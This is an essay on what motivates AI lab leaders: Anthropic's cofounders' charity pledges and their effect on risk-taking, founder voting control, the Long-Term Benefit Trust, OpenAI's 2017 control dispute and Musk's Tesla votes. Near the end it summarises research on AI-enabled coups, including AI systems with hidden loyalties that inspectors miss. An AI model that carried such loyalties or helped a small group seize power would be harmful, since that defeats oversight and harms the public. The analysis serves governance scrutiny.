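| Employees' gifts and Anthropic's match | About $20 billion from staff and $46 billion from the company | Not once shares are in a donor-advised fund | Mostly from spring 2027 |

The employee figures rescale an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which Canelakes reports at $95 a share.

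According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the company says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That total appears to include the cofounders' pledges, which make up about 8 percentage points of it and are the part the givers can most easily withdraw.

The commitments also differ in who pays. If the fund gives away its $70 billion, all shareholders bear the cost in proportion to what they own. The cofounders own about 10% of Anthropic, so their share would be about $7 billion, or $1 billion each. The personal pledge would cost each of them about $16 billion, so it is much better evidence of what they are willing to give up, provided they keep it.

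### What a higher share price is worth to someone who gives

As before, *s* is a founder's share of the company, but *g* now stands for the fraction of that stake pledged to charity, not for outside investments. Let *a* be what the founder thinks a dollar for charity is worth, compared with a dollar of their own. When the company gains a dollar in value, the founder's stake gains *s* dollars. The founder keeps 1 − *g* of that and gives away the rest, so the gain is worth

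*s*[(1 − *g*) + *ag*]

to them. Each Anthropic cofounder has an *s* of about 1.4% and a *g* of 0.8.

| Value of a charity dollar, *a* | What $1 of company value is worth to the founder | What a 1% fall in Anthropic's value costs them, in their own dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 cents | $42 million |
| 1 | 1.4 cents | $210 million |
| 2 | 2.52 cents | $378 million |

A founder who had made no pledge and planned to keep everything would value the dollar at 1.4 cents. A founder who doesn't care about charity but keeps the promise anyway loses four-fifths of their interest in the share price. The pledge makes no difference to a founder who values a dollar given to charity as much as a dollar kept. A founder who values the charity dollar twice as much cares 80% more about the price than an ordinary shareholder with the same stake.

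A founder with an *a* of 2 would want to give most of the money away even without announcing it, so the pledge does not create that extra interest in the price. A pledge changes the financial incentive only for founders who value charity less than their own money but still keep their word, and it always weakens the incentive for them. For other founders, its main effect is to give outsiders some information about *a*.

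Some older evidence suggests that *a* is well above zero for at least two of the cofounders. In 2010, while he was a graduate student, Amodei wrote a guest post for the charity evaluator GiveWell explaining how he had chosen where to donate. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls that he and Amodei spent a car journey in their student days discussing which charities do the most good. Kaplan told that story in 2025, when it suited the company, but Amodei wrote his post more than a decade before Anthropic existed.

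A high *a* doesn't necessarily mean a founder is very generous, though. A cofounder who keeps the promise still has about $4 billion, and another personal dollar can do very little for someone that rich. Giving money away can also buy influence and gratitude. The table measures everything in the founder's own dollars, so if those dollars hardly matter to the founder, a cost of $378 million may not matter much either.

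In a safety tradeoff, the pledge changes how heavily the founder weighs the share price but not which measures raise it. With *m*, *b* and *c* as before, the founder weighs

*s*[(1 − *g*) + *ag*](*mb* − *c*) + *v*.

For a sincere altruist, *v* includes the harm an AI system might do to strangers, which can easily outweigh the lost donations. Suppose a delay for testing takes 1%, or $15 billion, off Anthropic's value. The seven pledges would shrink by about $1.2 billion in total. That money could save 240,000 people at $5,000 a life, which is roughly GiveWell's estimate for its best charities. A cofounder who cares equally about everyone alive today should still accept the delay if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 34,000.

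This comparison overstates what the donations could do, because nobody could spend $112 billion saving lives at $5,000 each, and it leaves out future generations. It also assumes that the delay makes the world safer. A cofounder who thinks a less careful rival would use the time to pull ahead may believe the delay makes things worse, and would then see the lost donations as one more reason to hurry. Sincere givers can therefore disagree about a delay, depending on how much danger they think it removes, which nobody can infer from their pledges.

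The pledge can also lengthen or shorten a founder's pay horizon. A founder who gives shares to a foundation that will hold them for thirty years has a reason to care what Anthropic is worth in the 2050s. But one who expects AI to transform the world soon will want to spend the money soon, and so will want a high share price in the near term. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider of donor-advised funds, told Pollard that people in AI "are giving now". Charities would welcome quick giving, but it gives a founder the short horizon that is supposed to be bad for safety.

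### Gambling with money meant for charity

A pledge may also affect how much risk a founder will take. Suppose Anthropic could take a gamble that was equally likely to double a cofounder's $20 billion stake or cut it to $8 billion. The stake would then be worth $24 billion on average.

Economists often assume that people value their own wealth logarithmically, which means that each doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction. Under that assumption, a gamble with equal chances of doubling a founder's stake and cutting it to 40% of its value changes satisfaction by an average of ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 0.4, or about −0.11, so a founder who planned to keep the money would refuse. Money meant for charity may be different. If the ten-billionth dollar does as much good as the first, the gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.4, or 1.2 times the original stake, so a founder who planned to give everything away would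 accept.

An Anthropic cofounder who honors the pledge has $4 billion to keep and $16 billion to give away. Suppose the founder values the $4 billion logarithmically, scaled so that the next personal dollar counts as one dollar. For the personal share, the gamble is equivalent to losing about $0.45 billion, but it adds an average of $3.2 billion to the charitable share. The founder should therefore accept if they value a charity dollar at more than about 14 cents of their own money. Even a fairly selfish founder who honors the pledge might take a gamble that they would have refused without it.

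A frontier lab takes this sort of gamble when it orders computing power that it can afford only if revenue keeps growing fast, or when it releases a model whose failure could ruin the lab's reputation. The release is a safety decision, and the computing order can become one later because large bills make it harder for a company to delay a product.

The idea that altruists should take more financial risk comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good. Carl Shulman argued in *Salary or Startup?* (2012) that people who plan to donate their earnings should be more willing than others to choose risky careers, because a charity's beneficiaries gain about as much from a second million dollars as from the first, while someone who keeps the money gains much less from the second.

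Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away nearly everything he made, took this reasoning much further. In a 2020 Twitter thread, he argued for betting far more than someone with logarithmic preferences would, because he thought his own were closer to linear. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, later testified that he had said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good.

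People who keep accepting favourable gambles of this size will probably lose most of their money. After ten rounds of the gamble above, a few very lucky people pull the average result up to about six times the original stake, but someone who wins five rounds and loses five ends up with only a third of it. FTX collapsed in 2022, and Pollard recalls that Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Risk-neutral giving doesn't require fraud, and most people who favour it would never have used customers' deposits. But FTX's customers lost money on bets they had never agreed to, and people harmed by a dangerous AI system wouldn't have agreed to the risk either.

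The linear argument is weaker when one donor supplies most of a cause's money, because the best projects already have funding and each further dollar does less good. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety and animal welfare, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to Pollard. The cofounders' pledges are worth 14 times that. If the good done by their money also grew logarithmically, they should refuse the gamble for charity's sake, just as they would for their own. If it grew with the square root of the money, the gamble would be barely worth taking, at 1.02 times the value of declining it.

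How fast returns diminish depends on the cause. A small research field might struggle to spend even $1 billion a year well. Cash transfers to very poor people are much easier to scale up, since $112 billion divided among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty is only about $140 each. A cofounder who plans to fund cash transfers therefore has a better case for gambling than one who plans to fund research on AI safety.

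Paul Christiano noted in *Risk Aversion and Investment (for Altruists)* (2013) that donors to the same causes often own similar investments, so their fortunes rise and fall together. The pledges, the fund and the employees' gifts at Anthropic all consist of Anthropic stock, worth about $250 billion in total at the listing price. If the price fell by 60%, all of these donations would shrink at once, just when the causes most needed each remaining dollar. A cofounder who took the other donors into account should therefore take less risk with Anthropic than with an unrelated investment. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose organisation funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

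By contrast, the Public Benefit Fund's terms may encourage risk-taking. If the baseline is the $83 listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could give the fund another 2% of the company once the share price reached $124.50. That stake would be worth about $45 billion, but the fund would get none of it if the price reached only $124. A leader who cared about the fund might therefore prefer a risky plan that could reach $124.50 to a safe one that would fall just short. The effect is probably modest, because the board doesn't have to add the shares.

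### Whether the money will move

The Giving Pledge is the best record of how billionaires treat such promises. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded the campaign in 2010, and its signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth while alive or in their wills. Musk and Zuckerberg have signed it.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, examined whether signers had kept their pledges. It compared what each deceased signer had given, including bequests, with that amount plus the person's final net worth. Of the 22 American signers who had died, 13 had given less than half, although some of their estates were still being settled. The report says that eight kept the pledge, including Chuck Feeney, a founder of the retailer Duty Free Shoppers, who gave away his entire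 $8 billion fortune. These counts seem to leave one signer unaccounted for.

John and Laura Arnold were the only living original American signers of the Giving Pledge who had given away half their wealth. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old* puts their giving at $4.76 billion, mostly to their own foundation, and their remaining wealth at $2.93 billion. Thirty-two of the original signers were still billionaires, and the Institute for Policy Studies (2025) calculated that their wealth had grown by 283% since they signed.

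These figures are less damning than they look for living signers, who can still keep the promise in their wills. A fortune can also grow faster than its owner gives, so some signers have donated billions and still become richer. Taryn Jensen, the campaign's interim lead, told Fortune (2026) that the pledge "helped build norms where few existed" and that many signers had already met it. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the report, wants the campaign to continue and its organisers to work out how it can live up to its potential. The record shows how often people keep such promises, but not whether the promises make them give more, because nobody knows how much the signers would have given without the pledge.

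The cofounders could well do better. They are much younger than most of the signers who have died, and some of them cared about charity before they were rich. But they have promised 80% rather than half, and running their company leaves little time to choose charities. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects the new AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, though he told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

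A pledge changes a founder's incentives less if the founder might break it. Suppose a founder places no value on charity and will keep the pledge with probability *p*. A dollar of company value is then worth *s*(1 − *pg*) to that founder, on average. If *p* is 0.41, the Giving Pledge's record of nine out of 22, the dollar is worth about 0.94 cents, compared with 0.28 cents if the founder were certain to keep the pledge. A revocable pledge with that record would thus remove only about a third of the founder's interest in the share price, rather than four-fifths.

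Social pressure can also work against giving. Fortune reports that the investor Peter Thiel said he had "strongly discouraged" people from signing the Giving Pledge and gently encouraged signers to withdraw. He said most of the signers he had spoken to at least regretted signing. He has also urged Musk to withdraw, arguing that the money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates. Thiel may be exaggerating how many signers agree with him, but a pledge that depends on reputation is weaker if the people whose opinions matter to a founder come to see breaking it as sensible.

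Altman signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024 with his husband, Oliver Mulherin. Pollard (2024) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins the ranks of Warren Buffett* that Altman wanted to support "technology that helps create abundance for people". Since he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, the pledge mostly covers his outside investments, such as Helion. At Forbes's estimate of his wealth, $3.1 billion, it commits him to giving away at least $1.55 billion. The pledge does not remove his conflicts of interest, because if he values the causes he would fund, he still benefits from a deal that raises Helion's price.

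Altman signed the Giving Pledge six months after his dismissal from OpenAI and return, when he had good reason to want favourable publicity. Melinda French Gates has acknowledged that some people join the campaign "because it looks good", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That doesn't show that Altman joined for this reason. But signing cost him nothing at the time, so it is weak evidence about his motives.

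### How the cofounders could bind themselves

Some effective altruists have called on Anthropic's cofounders to make their pledges legally binding. The simplest way is to give shares to a donor-advised fund. The charity that runs the fund becomes the legal owner of the shares, and the founder can recommend grants but can't take the shares back. The founder usually gets an immediate tax deduction and avoids capital gains tax on the shares.

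Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has already done this with about 4.6 million shares. That is a little over 2% of what his 80% pledge covers. His co-founders may have made similar gifts that do not appear in the filing's ownership table, because the table would omit any shares a founder gave away without keeping the vote.

A founder who puts money in a donor-advised fund can't take it back to spend on themselves, but the money may not reach a working charity soon. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, while donor-advised funds have no such requirement. Collins and colleagues complained that most of the money from Giving Pledge signers went to foundations and donor-advised funds. A founder who wanted to answer this criticism could also commit to a schedule of grants.

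Making the gift irrevocable also does little to reduce a sincere giver's interest in Anthropic's share price. If the fund keeps the shares, the founder's charitable plans still depend on what Anthropic is worth. That dependence ends only if the fund sells the shares and buys something else. A delay that took 1% off Anthropic's value would then no longer reduce what the founder could give. Someone who wants the cofounders to make safety decisions without considering the share price should therefore ask them to sell early as well as sign a contract.

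Selling early raises less money for the causes if the share price later rises, as it has so far. A cofounder who had given away and sold all their shares in January 2026 would have raised far less than the same shares would bring today. A sale by all seven cofounders might also lower the price by making investors nervous. Both are reasons to wait, and waiting keeps a founder's plans tied to the company's success.

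Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have gone further than Anthropic's cofounders. Pollard cites a spokesperson who said that the couple transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally. Their choice shows that someone with a large stake can give it up before a listing, though it was easier for them in one respect because they already had a fortune from Facebook.

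### Whether doing good excuses doing harm

A pledge could also affect a founder's conscience through moral licensing, the idea in psychology that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. A cofounder who has promised $16 billion to charity might find it easier to cut a safety test short, or harder to believe that doing so was reckless.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested whether a firm's charitable giving makes its workers behave worse. They created a real firm, hired more than 3,000 people for short jobs and told some of them about the firm's giving. About 20% more workers shirked their main task when the firm used charity in this way. List and Momeni concluded that working for a charitable employer made people feel freer to misbehave.

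Other evidence for moral licensing is mixed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015), by Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg, combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method left a smaller effect and another left none. In 2014, Blanken, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Marijn Meijers failed three times to reproduce a well-known finding that people who write about their own good qualities then behave less generously. *Green Consumption Does Not Make People Cheat* (2019), by Jan Urban, Štěpán Bahník and Markéta Braun Kohlová, reported three failed attempts to show that buying environmentally friendly products makes people cheat.

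Even a reliable experimental effect might not apply to the head of an AI company. The workers in List and Momeni's experiment had little to lose from shirking and would never meet their employer. Colleagues, lawyers and a board review a cofounder's decision to release a model, and a bad decision could ruin the company. The experiment may be a better guide to Anthropic's staff, half of whom take part in the donation match, than to its founders.

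In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied a more similar group of 49 large American companies. Those that had behaved more responsibly tended to behave less responsibly later, especially when the chief executive cared about appearing moral. The sample is small, and some other change in the companies could explain both kinds of behaviour. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a public pledge as proof of good conduct elsewhere.

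A promise to give might also make a founder feel licensed to behave less ethically before giving anything up, which would be the worst case for a revocable pledge. This effect would be very hard to detect at Anthropic. If the cofounders became more willing to weaken safety measures after January 2026, it would be hard to attribute that to the pledge, because the company's revenue, rivals and models also changed enormously that year. Comparing the cofounders with each other wouldn't help either, because all seven promised the same 80%.

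## Control without ownership

The Anthropic cofounders pledged their shares but not their votes, so the seven could give away everything they promised and still outvote all other shareholders combined. Someone who cares more about running a frontier lab than about profiting from it would lose very little by making such a pledge. A leader who is indifferent to money may therefore still have a strong wish for control.

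### Why votes and shares come apart

Private benefits of control are what a person gains from running an organisation, beyond their share of its profits. Some are crude, such as jobs for relatives, while others are harder to value, such as choosing which projects go ahead or seeing one's own ideas carried out. Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn, in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (1985), studied 511 large US companies and found that ownership tended to be more concentrated in media and sports businesses. They suggested that owners accept lower profits in exchange for the enjoyment of influencing public opinion or running a winning team. Controlling a frontier AI lab probably gives a person more influence than controlling a newspaper.

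Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales tried to measure these benefits in *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), using 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries. Each share in a block earns the same dividend as any other share, so a buyer who pays more than the market price is presumably paying for control. The premium averaged 14% of the value of the company's equity, but only one or two percent in the United States. The method misses any benefit that a founder values and a buyer would not. For example, a founder may value control because they believe nobody else would run the company safely.

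If every share carries one vote, a founder who sells most of the company also loses control of it. Dual-class stock avoids this by giving some shares more votes than others. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis explained the danger of control without ownership in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (2000). If a decision costs the company *L*, controllers who own a fraction *s* of it lose only *sL*, so they go ahead whenever *L* is less than *v*/*s*, where *v* is again what the decision is worth to them apart from money. They would accept a loss to the company of up to twice *v* if they owned half the shares, and up to a hundred times *v* if they owned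 1%.

The formula works the same way when *v* is a concern for safety. A controller with few shares loses little money by being much more cautious or much more reckless than the other shareholders would like.

### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to protect them from outside shareholder pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that they needed special stock for this because seven people had split the founders' stake fairly evenly, and even together they would have had a limited voice after the IPO.

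| Holder | Class of stock | What the holder votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' company | F, one share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T, one share | Election and removal of four of seven directors | No |
| Public, staff and founders | A | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
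| Employees other than the cofounders | E | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' company decides by majority how to vote its share. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can therefore settle a general vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%, and the special share lapses only after the number of founders in the company has stayed below three for 90 days.

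To stay in the group, a founder has to keep 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. Each cofounder had about 240 million shares, so the minimum is about 4.8 million, worth roughly $400 million at $83 a share. The minimum for all seven is 33.6 million shares, worth about $2.8 billion, or 0.19% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. If four founders left and the other three kept only the minimum, two of them, with about $800 million in shares between them, could decide the general vote.

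The cofounders now own about 10% of Anthropic, so if protecting their influence were worth $100 million to them, they would accept a cost to the company of up to $1 billion. At the minimum holding, that limit would rise to about $54 billion. The higher figure assumes they stop caring about the shares they have given away, but founders with charitable plans would still care about them.

After giving away the pledged 80%, a cofounder would still have ten times as many shares as the rule requires.

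Dario Amodei also kept the votes on the shares he put in donor-advised funds. Those few million votes matter little beside the founders' 50.1%, but someone who only wanted to fund good causes would not need them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders can win any general vote, but only the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their special share lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. The board can replace the chief executive.

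Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's power to choose directors, which grew in stages as time passed and the company raised more money. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic added the trust because it wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while allowing investors to profit. Its status as a public benefit corporation requires directors to balance profit against the public interest, but does not give people without shares the power to choose those directors.

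The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust has not always had its majority on the board in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust had chosen three of the directors serving in early October, and its fourth seat had been vacant since May. Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative held the other three seats. If the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei would normally have broken the tie as chief executive.

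*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. That power is probably narrower than it sounds. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. However, Anthropic must warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so they have a chance to object through their directors.

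The trust's independence also depends on who can change it. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. As recently as June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can now overrule it if the employees vote with them.

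Employees could therefore decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trust. If the trust's directors wanted to halt a release and the founders disagreed, the founders would need the staff's support to overrule the trust. Many employees own valuable shares and work for the founders, so they aren't neutral. But they also know more about the models than the trustees do, and some joined because they worried about AI. Their votes could protect safety if the founders had become careless but the staff had not.

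### Founders as guardians of safety

Anthropic argues in its filing that the seven founders should have control because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". With 50.1% of the vote, they can overrule short-term investors who may object to spending on long-range safety research, and a hostile buyer could not take over the company by buying shares. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, which would slow a takeover after the founders have gone.

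Founder control could also protect safety from the trust's decisions. The trustees are part-time outsiders, and they might appoint directors who care more about national advantage or rapid medical progress than about testing. The seven founders, who have worked on dangerous models for years, could then be more cautious than those directors.

These arguments assume that the founders will stay more careful than the shareholders they can ignore. If they don't, public shareholders can't vote them out. The trust is the only body in the structure meant to be independent of the founders, and they helped choose its first members. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly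 requires the company to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model.

Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support this. They have run charities, advised governments and managed a central bank, which should help them recognise a conflict of interest or misleading accounts. It is much less clear that they could tell whether an unfinished safety test justified a month's delay. They would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to explain the results.

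Anthropic has also given one of its founders, Daniela Amodei, a part in choosing its overseers. KSL reports that she sits on the nominating and governance committee, which Nasdaq's rules don't require to be independent because Anthropic counts as a controlled company. The trust still elects its four directors, so her seat doesn't give her control of the board, but it is an odd choice for a company whose case for its structure rests on independent oversight.

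### The struggle for OpenAI in 2017

The founders of OpenAI argued about control when it had no product and no shareholders. By the summer of 2017 they thought a nonprofit could not raise enough money to keep up with Google DeepMind, and they began discussing a for-profit company with Musk, their main donor. Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk at first wanted 90% of the equity. By Altman's account, Musk later lowered the figure but always asked for a majority.

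In an email that September, Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He imagined the board growing to 12 people, or perhaps 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world.

Brockman and Sutskever did not believe Musk. On 20 September they sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which court filings in Musk's lawsuit later made public. They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might use artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) to create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could choose to become a dictator himself. He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated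 the job.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you", they wrote. They said his stated reasons had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Musk replied the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for them to create a startup. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who passed messages between the founders, told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and had found their messages inconsistent and sometimes childish. The published emails don't include an answer from Altman about the title.

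Altman has since described himself as the person who resisted one-man control. He testified that Musk's demands had made him extremely uncomfortable, because the founders had started OpenAI partly to keep any one person from controlling AGI. In an April 2026 blog post, he compared wanting to be the one who controls AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and proposed sharing the technology widely. He may well have believed this in 2017, but he gave both accounts while Musk was suing him.

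If the notes that OpenAI published in January 2026 are accurate, Musk wanted both money and control. According to them, he said he deserved a majority of the equity and needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He also said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before, and when the founders discussed succession, he talked about his children controlling AGI.

The September email is better evidence than any of these later accounts. Brockman and Sutskever wrote it to the two people it criticised, during the dispute and years before the lawsuit. They weren't neutral, since a smaller role for Musk left more for them. Brockman asked in his journal that month whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Still, the email shows that all four men cared about who would run the company, at a time when they could only guess what it would be worth. It records no disagreement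 about how much testing a model should have. Each side said it was guarding against a dictatorship and thought its own control was safer.

Early in 2018, Musk tried another route by proposing to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his electric car company. He left OpenAI's board when the others refused. Altman became chief executive in 2019. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal group at OpenAI now assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but that Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release, Altman makes some of the most important safety decisions in the industry without shares or shareholder votes, for as long as the board keeps him in the job.

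### Musk's votes at Tesla

Musk was much more open about wanting control at Tesla. In January 2024, when he owned about 13% of the company, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making it a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He wanted "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". He said he would otherwise rather build products elsewhere.

Musk said he would accept dual-class stock, which would have given him more votes without more of the profits, but he had been told Tesla could not introduce it after going public. That offer is fairly good evidence that he meant what he said about control. On a call with investors in October 2025, he asked whether shareholders could oust him after he had built an "enormous robot army", and said he would not be comfortable building it without strong influence.

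Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay award for Musk the next month, with more than 75% of votes in favour. It could give him roughly another 12% of the company if Tesla meets a series of targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion, at which point the award would be worth about $1 trillion. Because the award offered both voting power and money, his acceptance is weak evidence of which he wanted more.

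His Tesla argument is also hard to reconcile with SpaceX, where he holds more than 82% of the votes. If it is important that shareholders can overturn him at a company that builds robots, it should be at least as important at one that trains frontier models.

### What founders give up for control

A leader who accepts less money to stay in charge gives better evidence of wanting control than one who asks for control. Noam Wasserman, who studies startups, described this as a choice between being rich and being king. *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), his study of 212 American startups, found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Most of those who gave up the job did so unwillingly.

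Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) examined 6,130 American startups for two kinds of founder control, holding the chief executive's job and controlling the board. Each additional kind of control a founder kept was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. Investors often ask for board seats or a new chief executive in exchange for money, so a founder who refuses may have to grow the company with less.

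Suppose a startup would be worth $100 million if its founder gave up both kinds of control. If keeping each kind lowered the value by 20%, keeping both would reduce it to $64 million. A founder with a quarter of the shares would then be paying $9 million to stay in charge, assuming control caused the whole difference. That assumption is uncertain, since investors may have avoided some startups because they were weak, leaving the founders in charge of companies that were already worth less.

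People seem to value making decisions even when it costs them money. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants set the terms on which they would hand a decision to someone else, then valued the gambles that would have resulted from keeping it or handing it over. A large majority had kept decisions even when they valued the gamble from handing them over more. The stakes were small and the decisions trivial, but the participants had no company to protect and no mission that could explain their choices.

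Anthropic's cofounders did not face Wasserman's dilemma in its usual form, because they kept the chief executive's job and gained a majority of the votes while investors still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Ritter's figures suggest that investors rarely value companies less for such arrangements. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with dual-class stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand extra votes more easily, so the votes may not have caused the gains. The special share shows that the seven cofounders wanted control, but not how much money they would have given up for it.

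*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, is less reassuring for shareholders. As the gap widened between insiders' votes and their share of the profits, chief executives were paid more and companies more often made acquisitions that destroyed value. At the minimum holding, Anthropic's founders would have one of the widest gaps possible. They might use their control for safety research instead of acquisitions, but shareholders would be just as unable to stop them.

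### When a wish for control favours safety

A leader's wish for control favours safety when others are pressing for less caution. If shareholders want an early release and the founders want another month of tests, it helps if the founders dislike taking orders. But votes can't remove every kind of pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets, and Google doesn't need a vote on its Class N shares to do so.

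The same wish for control becomes dangerous when the pressure comes from people asking for more caution. A founder who resents investors may resent trustees, regulators and outside testers for the same reason. An overseer who stops a release can look much like a shareholder who forces one to people inside the company, since both take the decision away from them.

Control can also give a leader a reason to hurry, because controlling a lab that has fallen behind brings little influence over how AI develops. As an invented example, suppose a leader would value being in charge of the first lab to build AGI at $100 billion, and thinks a three-month delay would cut the chance of that from 40% to 35%. The delay would reduce the expected value of that influence by $5 billion, 25 times what an Anthropic cofounder loses on paper when the share price falls by 1%. A leader who owns no shares could lose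 just as much influence by waiting, and giving away equity would not reduce the loss.

The most extreme danger is that a few people use AI to take power over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of that work and might obey whoever controlled it. Their paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), warns about systems built to be loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that inspectors would miss, and a small group keeping the most powerful systems for itself. Heads of frontier labs and heads of state would be unusually well placed to do all of this.

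In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed AI companies among those who might misuse the technology to gain power, though he found this awkward to say as the head of one. He thought their governance deserved close scrutiny. Nobody has produced evidence that a lab leader is planning to misuse AI this way. The concern is how few people would have to agree to it. Four of Anthropic's founders can decide a general vote, while Musk alone can decide one at SpaceX.

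Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that labs let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and give several groups access to the most capable systems, so that no leader can use those systems in secret. A founder who wants control only to keep investors from rushing a release would lose little by accepting both measures, because neither gives shareholders any power. If a founder sought voting control in the name of safety and then refused these checks, that motive would be hard to believe.

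## Legacy, recognition and the appeal of the work

Altman told Vanity Fair that power was closer to the truth than money as a reason for running OpenAI, and he gave other reasons too. Dina reports him saying that it was the most interesting and most impactful job in the world, and that he wanted to leave a mark. Interesting work and a lasting mark are different rewards, and people often confuse both with credit for being first. A leader could want any of the three without owning equity, but would receive them at different times, so they would affect safety decisions differently.

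### When each reward arrives

A leader who wants to be remembered well cares how people will judge them decades from now, long after any lock-up on their shares has ended. This gives them a reason to fund research that may produce nothing before 2032, and to dread being blamed for a disaster. But the effect depends largely on what they hope to be remembered for. Someone who wants to be known for ending cancer may see each month of delay as a month of avoidable deaths.

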